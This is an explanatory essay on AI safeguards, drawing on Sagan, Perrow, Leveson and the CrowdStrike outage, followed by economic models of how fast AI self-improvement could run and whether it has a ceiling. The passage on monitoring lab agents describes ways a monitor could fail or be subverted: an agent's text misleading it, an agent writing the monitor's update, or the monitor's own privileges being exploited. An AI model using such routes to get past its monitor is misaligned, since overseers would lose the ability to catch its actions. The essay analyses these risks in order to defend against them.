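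Other writers blame political pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had come to accept known dangers. Those explanations could also be partly right, but one of the managers later described relying on the second ring in the way Sagan suggests. Sagan also cites research on childproof aspirin bottles, which found that poisonings rose because parents stopped keeping the bottles in the medicine cabinet.

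The design researcher Don Norman describes a fourth mechanism in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a safeguard gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping open locked doors or writing down complicated passwords. A monitor that kept interrupting an AI company's experiments would give conscientious engineers a reason to switch it off.

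In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a security force that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. Only common-mode error, in which some guards work for the terrorists, made security backfire without the other two mechanisms. Security rose at first, then fell because the managers' ability to supervise guards had not grown with the force. Shirking made this decline worse but on its own only wasted guards. Overcompensation on its own led to more risky facilities, which left the system closer to the point where infiltrators could do serious damage. When supervision grew with the number of guards, security reached the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strengths of these effects, so the simulation is better evidence of how they might combine than of how often they occur.

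### The break-even point

Suppose a system has a 0.01 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a safeguard would cut this to 0.001. That removes 0.009 of risk, so the safeguard helps only if it adds less than that. If it adds 0.002, the total risk falls to 0.003, and the safeguard is worth having.

A second safeguard just as good as the first might make the system more dangerous. If it works independently, it cuts the remaining risk from 0.001 to 0.0001, a reduction of only 0.0009. If it also adds 0.002 of new risk, the total risk rises. Each new layer has less risk left to remove, but the risk it adds doesn't necessarily shrink. If the safeguards can fail together, a further layer removes even less.

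People can overcompensate for a safeguard by using the system so much more that the total risk rises. If a safeguard makes each use ten times safer, the total risk falls only if people use the system less than ten times as often as before.

The calculation also has to account for how bad each failure would be. If the safeguard's own failures cause an outage that does a hundredth as much harm as the disaster, the safeguard would be worth having as long as the chance of an outage in a year stayed below 90%. A safeguard that often stops a system unnecessarily can therefore be a good one, although it may annoy its users, who may then try to get round it.

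The risk that a safeguard adds is hard to estimate. Sagan warns that designers of complex systems often can't tell when to stop adding safety devices, because they can't predict the probability of very rare events. Bunn suggests collecting data from exercises. At US nuclear sites, mock attackers with harmless weapons already try to break in, and these tests have revealed weaknesses for the sites to repair. An AI developer could pay people to attack a monitor as well as try to get past it. Exercises will underestimate shirking, though, because everybody knows a test is taking place.

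### A monitor is also software

A program that monitors an AI system adds to the attack surface. It must read what the system produces, and some of that text could contain instructions aimed at the monitor. It has privileges, such as permission to open private files or stop other programs. It also needs updates, and anyone who can alter those can alter the monitor. Attackers can exploit any of these, and honest mistakes can also introduce faults through them.

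On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of hacking. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see what other programs do. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

That morning, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file to help Falcon recognise new kinds of attack. The company later said that the file made Falcon look for 21 pieces of information when it had received only 20. Falcon tried to get the missing one from a part of memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike used another program to check such files before release, but that program also checked the file as if all 21 pieces would be supplied, so it approved the file. The company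 then released it widely without first trying it on a small group of customers.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers that had received it crashed each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. A spare Windows computer would not have helped if it had received the same file.

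The features that did the damage were there for good reasons. Falcon needs access to the kernel to catch well-hidden attacks, and it needs quick updates because attackers keep changing their methods. Customers may still have been better off with Falcon, since it might have prevented break-ins worse than the outage. But the outage is a strong argument for sending updates to a few machines first, which would have kept most of the benefit and removed much of the added risk.

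### Monitoring AI that helps to build AI

The same trade-off is harder inside an AI laboratory. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that AI systems doing research there have "insider-level access" to the laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these systems could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. The researchers say this is already a security problem.

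A monitor has to see what such an agent does, so it may need much of the same access. The laboratory then has two programs with an insider's privileges. If the monitor is a language model, it also reads text written by the agent, which might mislead it whether or not the agent intended this. Where AI writes most of the code, the agent might write the monitor's next update. A fault could then pass from the agent into the monitor and remain there after people repaired the agent, much as Thompson's hidden password survived in the compiler after he cleaned the source code.

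Laboratories may still have good reason to monitor their agents, because an agent with insider access may pose such a large risk that even a flawed monitor easily passes the break-even test. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, however. Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments.

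### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers developed high reliability theory to explain why some hazardous operations, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, have so few accidents. At least three people control the setting of a carrier's arresting gear, which stops a plane as it lands, and a more senior officer oversees them. The researchers also found that staff in these organisations knew their equipment extremely well, paid attention to small problems and made safety a priority.

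Their work challenges one of Perrow's main arguments. Perrow thinks that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complex systems need the people closest to the problem to make decisions, because they can see what is going wrong. He doubts that an organisation can do both. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that high reliability organisations do both by centralising their goals and safety culture while leaving many decisions to staff on the spot.

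Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both theories in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that Perrow's classification makes poor predictions. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rates mining as much less prone to such accidents, but it has a long record of them. They also say that the high reliability researchers mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart so that they have time to correct mistakes, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing.

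This explains much of the disagreement about redundancy. According to Leveson and colleagues, redundancy works well against random failures of individual parts in a loosely coupled system, but it does not protect against design errors and can increase the risk in a complex, tightly coupled system. An accident can also happen without any part failing. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced stray signals, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still descending. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. Similarly, two AI safeguards could pass separate tests and still cause a failure together.

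Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling between its parts. An AI laboratory could follow this advice by denying an agent access to files it does not need, instead of adding a monitor to watch how it uses them.

They also doubt that other organisations can copy high-reliability organisations, which had nearly complete knowledge of their technology and changed it slowly. Aircraft carriers have had only a few major changes in about 75 years. A self-improving AI would offer neither advantage. One carrier rule may transfer better. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, because aborting nearly always makes things safer and requires no knowledge of the wider situation. A laboratory could similarly let a monitor pause an agent but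 not change it. But pausing is not always safe. At busy airports, planes that broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from another runway.

The dispute between the two theories may also have distracted researchers from how people build safety-critical software. Ding (2024) examined military accidents, including the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, and found that choices by procurement officials and contractors had "set end-users up to fail". A new safeguard can do the same if its developers do not understand how people will use it.

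In 2009, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed a reconciliation, arguing that both sides had neglected time. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, staff at first follow the procedures and understand the system, and high reliability theory explains why accidents are rare. Practice then slowly departs from the procedures, and the parts of the organisation begin to work more separately. This may cause little trouble until an emergency forces them to work closely together again. They are no longer prepared for that, so a normal accident can follow.

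Perrow replied that complexity and coupling are properties of the system, however long it has been running, and that good practice cannot make system accidents avoidable. If Shrivastava and colleagues are right, regular drills could keep a backup useful for as long as people need it. In Perrow's view, drills may prevent many ordinary accidents, but only a simpler or more loosely coupled design will remove the danger of a system accident.

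### Putting the layers in order

Security engineers have another reply to the claim that more safeguards mean a larger attack surface. If the layers are in the right order, attackers can reach an inner layer only after getting past an outer one. For example, a thief who cannot get into a bank cannot exploit a faulty lock on its vault.

Suppose a thief has an independent 10% chance of getting through each of two doors. If one door is behind the other, he reaches the money 1% of the time. If both doors lead from the street straight to the money, he reaches it 19% of the time. Compared with having only one door, adding the second cuts the risk tenfold in the first layout but nearly doubles it in the other.

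CrowdStrike's customers trusted its updates and let them through their outer defenses, so a faulty file could go straight to the kernel. The program looked like an inner layer because many customers also had firewalls to keep attackers out, but these outer layers gave no protection against anything that arrived through an update.

An extra safeguard increases the danger from attack when it opens a new route to what it protects or gives new powers to whoever controls it. A monitor that can edit training code, or that accepts updates from the agent it watches, might do either. A monitor adds less danger if it sits behind the laboratory's other defences, reads only a copy of the agent's work, and can only pause the agent. An attacker who took over such a monitor could interrupt the research or let a harmful action pass. The interruption might be expensive, but the harmful action would also have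 gone ahead with no monitor, unless people had dropped another check because they trusted the monitor.

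## How fast could self-improvement go?

A monitor that pauses an agent is only useful if people have time to find out what went wrong before the next generation arrives. That time depends on how fast the self-improvement loop runs. Economists model this speed with a number called the return to research, or r. With AI systems doing all AI research, progress would keep getting faster if r stayed above 1 and would slow down if r were below 1.

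### The return to research

If a company's AI systems did all its research on a fixed number of chips, the company could expand its research workforce only by improving its software. If the AI researchers halved the computing power each of them needed, the company could run twice as many, and the larger workforce would look for the next improvement.

Improvements also get harder to find. For example, people have already removed duplicated text from training data and can't gain from doing it twice. The larger workforce therefore faces harder problems than the smaller one did.

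Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, twice as much research makes the software four times as efficient. The company then has four times the workforce and reaches the next improvement sooner. If r is 0.5, twice as much research raises efficiency by only about 41%, and the workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty.

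The usual equation for this is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, and r is λ/β.

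With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is about 71% as long if r is 2 and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses for the current pace of software progress. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

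| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 192 years | 384 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 21 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 7 weeks | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 71% | 6 days | 15 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but all ten still happen within nine years. Showing that r is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out runaway acceleration, but not a very large change within a decade.

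### What researchers have estimated

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and effort 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07.

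Other estimates use different fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Two more come from Forethought, a research organisation. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to estimate how far it would go.

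| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |

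Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

Chan and colleagues point out that companies were also buying far more chips in the same years. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on this extra hardware. If so, r would be lower once the hardware stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and counting those might raise r. Economists have tested the equation only on growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it would hold for a workforce that grew a hundredfold.

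Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's estimate and nothing else slowed AI progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. AI systems would then make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Tadepalli assumes that λ can't exceed 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold rise would still happen, but it would take about 23 months, half a year longer.

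Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of progress into less than one, with about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. A commenter on the LessWrong version still worried that people would mistake the model's formal presentation for evidence, when many of the inputs were guesses.

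### How long each generation takes

Taken literally, the equation gives an impossible result at r = 2. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into the first 15.4 months, and the software becomes infinitely efficient. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this. He shows that it could happen only if the generation time, the time to go once round the loop, shrank rapidly towards zero.

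In the equation, every small improvement feeds back into the research at once, but a real system has to finish building a successor before the successor can help. Suppose that each generation takes three months, and that the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times, the third eight times, and so on. The system is then about a thousand times as capable after one year and about 69 billion times as capable after two, when people have had only eight generations to inspect. This growth is faster than any steady exponential, but capability is still finite on every date.

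Three months is a realistic generation time at present, because training a leading model can take that long or longer. A company could shorten this time by repeatedly training one model further instead of starting again. More efficient training would also let the company reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method could go. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when nobody can shorten the generation time further.

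### More researchers or better ones

The AI workforce in these models could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

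Twenty million researchers would help only if they were good enough. Ord observes that recent models of self-improvement often measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. Similarly, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

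He therefore splits progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research the AI systems get done per unit of computing power on tasks they can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up with millions of AI researchers that still depend on people to finish the remaining tasks. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, leaving less computing time for each.

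Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software and the rest to larger computers. He calculates from the time people took on the 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work people still had to do.

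On these figures, the return for capability is 3.45, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, as shown in the table. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could therefore answer much of the question by publishing how quickly the cost of running their best models is falling.

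The capability estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on AI research being a collection of tasks much like METR's. METR can time people on its tasks because they have a clear end. But research also involves choosing which idea a team should spend the next six months on. That work has no obvious length, and it may be one of the last things AI systems learn to do well.

### Experiments need computing power

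Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. If an AI company has a fixed number of chips, extra researchers might have to wait to use them and so add little to the pace of progress. But good AI researchers might choose their experiments so well that they need to run fewer.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine whether chips can replace researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Companies should have shifted heavily towards chips if the two can replace each other, but changed the balance little if they need both in fixed proportions. The paper measures this with σ, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of chips to staff when salaries rise by 1% relative to chip prices. The two are substitutes if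 σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

With 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found a σ of 2.58, which would let a large AI workforce make up for scarce chips. In a second version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Each such experiment has become more expensive, even though chips have become cheaper, because those models have grown so fast. This time σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

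If the second version is right, a software explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as research went on. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. More efficient software wouldn't remove the shortage either. Each experiment would need less compute, but the company would use the same efficiency gains to train a larger leading model, and would then need larger experiments to match.

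A company could get round this by learning more from small experiments. If it could predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from one a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many tests. But that would be a one-time gain, and the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions for research to keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate from very small models, though they may learn little from them about which methods work at the largest scale.

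The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results would change little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

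Some software improvements also work well only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If most progress is like this, better software would soon stop helping a company that couldn't buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

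Training data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but checking an answer in biology may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment.

In reality, the number of chips is not fixed. The world's supply of computing power for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a company whose AI gets better can use the extra revenue to buy more. So even if σ is close to zero, progress would continue roughly as fast as companies could build and power data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

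### The work that is left over

Even if chips were plentiful, the tasks that people still had to do would limit how much AI could speed up a project. Human code review, the bottleneck at Anthropic, is one such task. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 of them tenfold. Those 80 hours become 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

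Amdahl's law sets a fixed limit on the speed-up only while the share of work left to people stays the same. The limit is fivefold when people do 20% of the work, twentyfold at 5% and a hundredfold at 1%. A sceptic therefore has to show that the last tasks will stay hard to automate for a long time, not just that some are hard today. Chan and colleagues report that, in one economic model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite these bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

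Progress might also speed up in only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the result, as in software and mathematics. Making a training program run faster is that kind of task, so a company's models could quickly get better at making models more efficient while improving slowly at running a business or a clinical trial.

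### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March. "Led" means that Claude completed the work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level. Anthropic calculated these shares by dividing its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it took, and rating how far Claude had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

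The 26% figure is a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude does help with the rest, so the true speed-up could be higher. But the share of work that AI leads can rise steeply long before the overall pace does.

Anthropic has also measured how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the program was at the start and does not measure the speed-up in real training. The results are good evidence that models have improved at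 tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step and had its models suggest what to do instead. A Claude model acting as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models may therefore be useful for catching researchers' mistakes but not yet fit to do the researchers' jobs.

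In a longer test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two people had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ideal result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

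In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

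METR, an outside reviewer, criticized this kind of evidence when it examined a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR objected that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on its own tests and other evidence that had come out since.

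### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI can make research faster without making it keep accelerating. If a tool doubles everyone's output, progress goes twice as fast and then stays at that pace. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong that feedback would have to be. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assumed a return to research of 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, which is roughly 15% per point.

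Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

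The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If productivity actually doubled instead of quadrupling, each point was worth only about 4%. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples every year, but the highest estimate they list is a tenfold rise. With that figure and the rest of the calculation unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and 9% would be enough to meet it.

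An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last 5. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last 5 points would have raised productivity by about 15%, which is right at the threshold. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about the last few months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

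Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and people with a strong forecasting record 8%, that the growth of effective compute, which combines the gains from more chips and better software, would triple by 2029. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says he has reluctantly concluded that there is a 60% or greater chance of AI research with no people involved by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, while the survey was about speed, so he could be right about 2028 and progress could still slow down afterwards if r turns out to be below 1.

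## Does self-improvement have a ceiling?

Self-improvement has to stop somewhere, if only because a finite supply of energy can power only so much computing. People disagree about where, and critics point to three kinds of limit. One method of improvement may run out of gains while another still works, progress may have to wait for more or better hardware, or intelligence itself may have a maximum that no method or hardware could exceed. Critics have good arguments that particular methods run out and that hardware holds progress back, but their arguments that intelligence stops near the human level are much weaker.

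### A compiler that improves itself once

In his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave an example of a self-improvement method that stops yielding gains. Suppose a programmer has an old compiler that produces slow programs. She writes the source code for a new compiler that will produce fast programs, and translates it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one made it. She then uses the new compiler to translate its own source code, which gives her a compiler that both runs fast and produces fast programs.

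If she repeats the step, she gets an identical copy. The compiler has improved itself once, and any further gain has to come from somebody writing better source code.

Chiang is right about compilers, but a compiler that compiles itself doesn't search for a better design, as an agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. His example therefore shows that applying a fixed design to itself has a limit, but not how far a system could get by changing its design. The example still fits many current agents fairly well, because they edit only their scaffolds, and most of their ability comes from the model's weights.

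### Do self-improving agents level off?

The clearest published figures come from an agent that tuned another model's training. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, had spent months cutting the time needed to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the task to an agent called Autoresearch. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, the agent cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, and to 1 hour 39 minutes after another five days.

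The agent improved on the work of an unusually skilled engineer by 18% in total. It saved about six minutes a day at first but less than two minutes a day afterwards, probably because it found the easiest changes early. Autoresearch was not improving itself, so making the chatbot faster did not make the agent better at finding the next change. One would expect an ordinary search to slow down like this, and the slowdown isn't evidence of how a recursive search would behave.

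The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test because the agents that make the changes also improve. In a comparison run, the researchers kept the agent that made the changes fixed, so improvements in the agents it produced did not feed back into the search. Progress tapered off early, and the best result stayed below 40%, compared with 50% for the full system. Feeding improvements back raised the level the system reached, at least on this benchmark.

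The full system ran for 80 rounds, which is too few to show whether it had reached a plateau. Scores sometimes fell before they rose again, so a flat stretch might have been temporary. Other published runs are also short, such as the AFlow search, which lasted 20 rounds. No general figure exists for how many rounds an agent takes to level off.

When such an agent levels off, changing a part it could not edit may improve its performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, for example, improved again when it ran on a newer model. A plateau in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence about what a system could do if it also trained its own models.

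### One system against a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that any single system could improve itself far ahead of everyone else. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. He thinks innovation consists mostly of many small gains that different people and firms make and borrow from one another. A modern car, for instance, owes its reliability to thousands of improvements in steel, rubber, lubricants and machine tools, and no carmaker could have made them all. An AI working alone would likewise lack most of the improvements it needed.

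Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that designs algorithms, saved 0.7% of Google's computing power by changing how the company spreads work across its data centres, and sped up the training of Google's Gemini model by 1%. Hindustan Times reports that Autoresearch's changes were also ordinary, such as better starting values for a training run. These are the small gains that Hanson describes, but a single program found each set of them inside one project, so small gains don't have to come from all over an economy.

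In a related claim, Chiang says that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post that accepts most of his essay). On this view, people get better at making tools because each generation inherits the tools and knowledge of the last, while individual brains stay much the same.

Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). One of his examples is a chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky suggests that large groups combine their thinking badly because they can only exchange it slowly in words.

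Kasparov's game shows that one mind can beat many when they all work on the same problem. It is less useful against Hanson, who argues that an economy's members know different things. Kasparov had also learned chess from other people's games and books.

Hanson's argument applies only to improvement by one system in isolation, not to what AI systems could achieve if they traded and shared ideas as firms do. Hanson himself thinks growth could become extremely fast. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he describes an economy of copied human minds that might double in size every month or so.

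### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. People with very high IQs do not take over the world, which suggests to him that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. He concluded that improving an AI's "brain" alone could not make it arbitrarily intelligent.

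In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet says self-improvement is real but typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but argues that it may need very little. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It started with none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. He also argues that people with high IQs all have brains of about the same size and design, so their careers are a poor guide to what a mind a thousand times larger or faster could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would be a poor guide to what people can do.

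Arifette and Dabert, two master's students who wrote a sceptical post about self-improvement, object that AlphaGo Zero improved only at Go, in an environment that people had carefully designed. This objection is serious because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner immediately, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for results. An AI learning which drugs cure a disease would have to wait to see whether patients recovered. Chollet's argument is therefore strongest where the world responds slowly, but slow feedback limits the speed of improvement more than the final level.

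Chollet also argued that science advances at a steady rate even though people put more and more effort into it. He said physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames bureaucracies for wasting researchers' time. He also blames the need for every newborn to learn everything from the beginning, whereas an AI could copy what its predecessor knew.

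Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, even for better researchers. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are warier and live deeper. A better angler will catch more of them, but they are still harder to catch than the first ones were. He grants that an AI would escape another cause of slower research, the burden of learning what others already know. But he uses drug research to show how steep the decline can be. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

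Thorstad argues persuasively that ideas get harder to find, and most models of self-improvement already include this effect through the return to research. However, it does not by itself imply a ceiling. Even if each discovery takes more effort than the last, progress continues as long as research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

### What hardware allows

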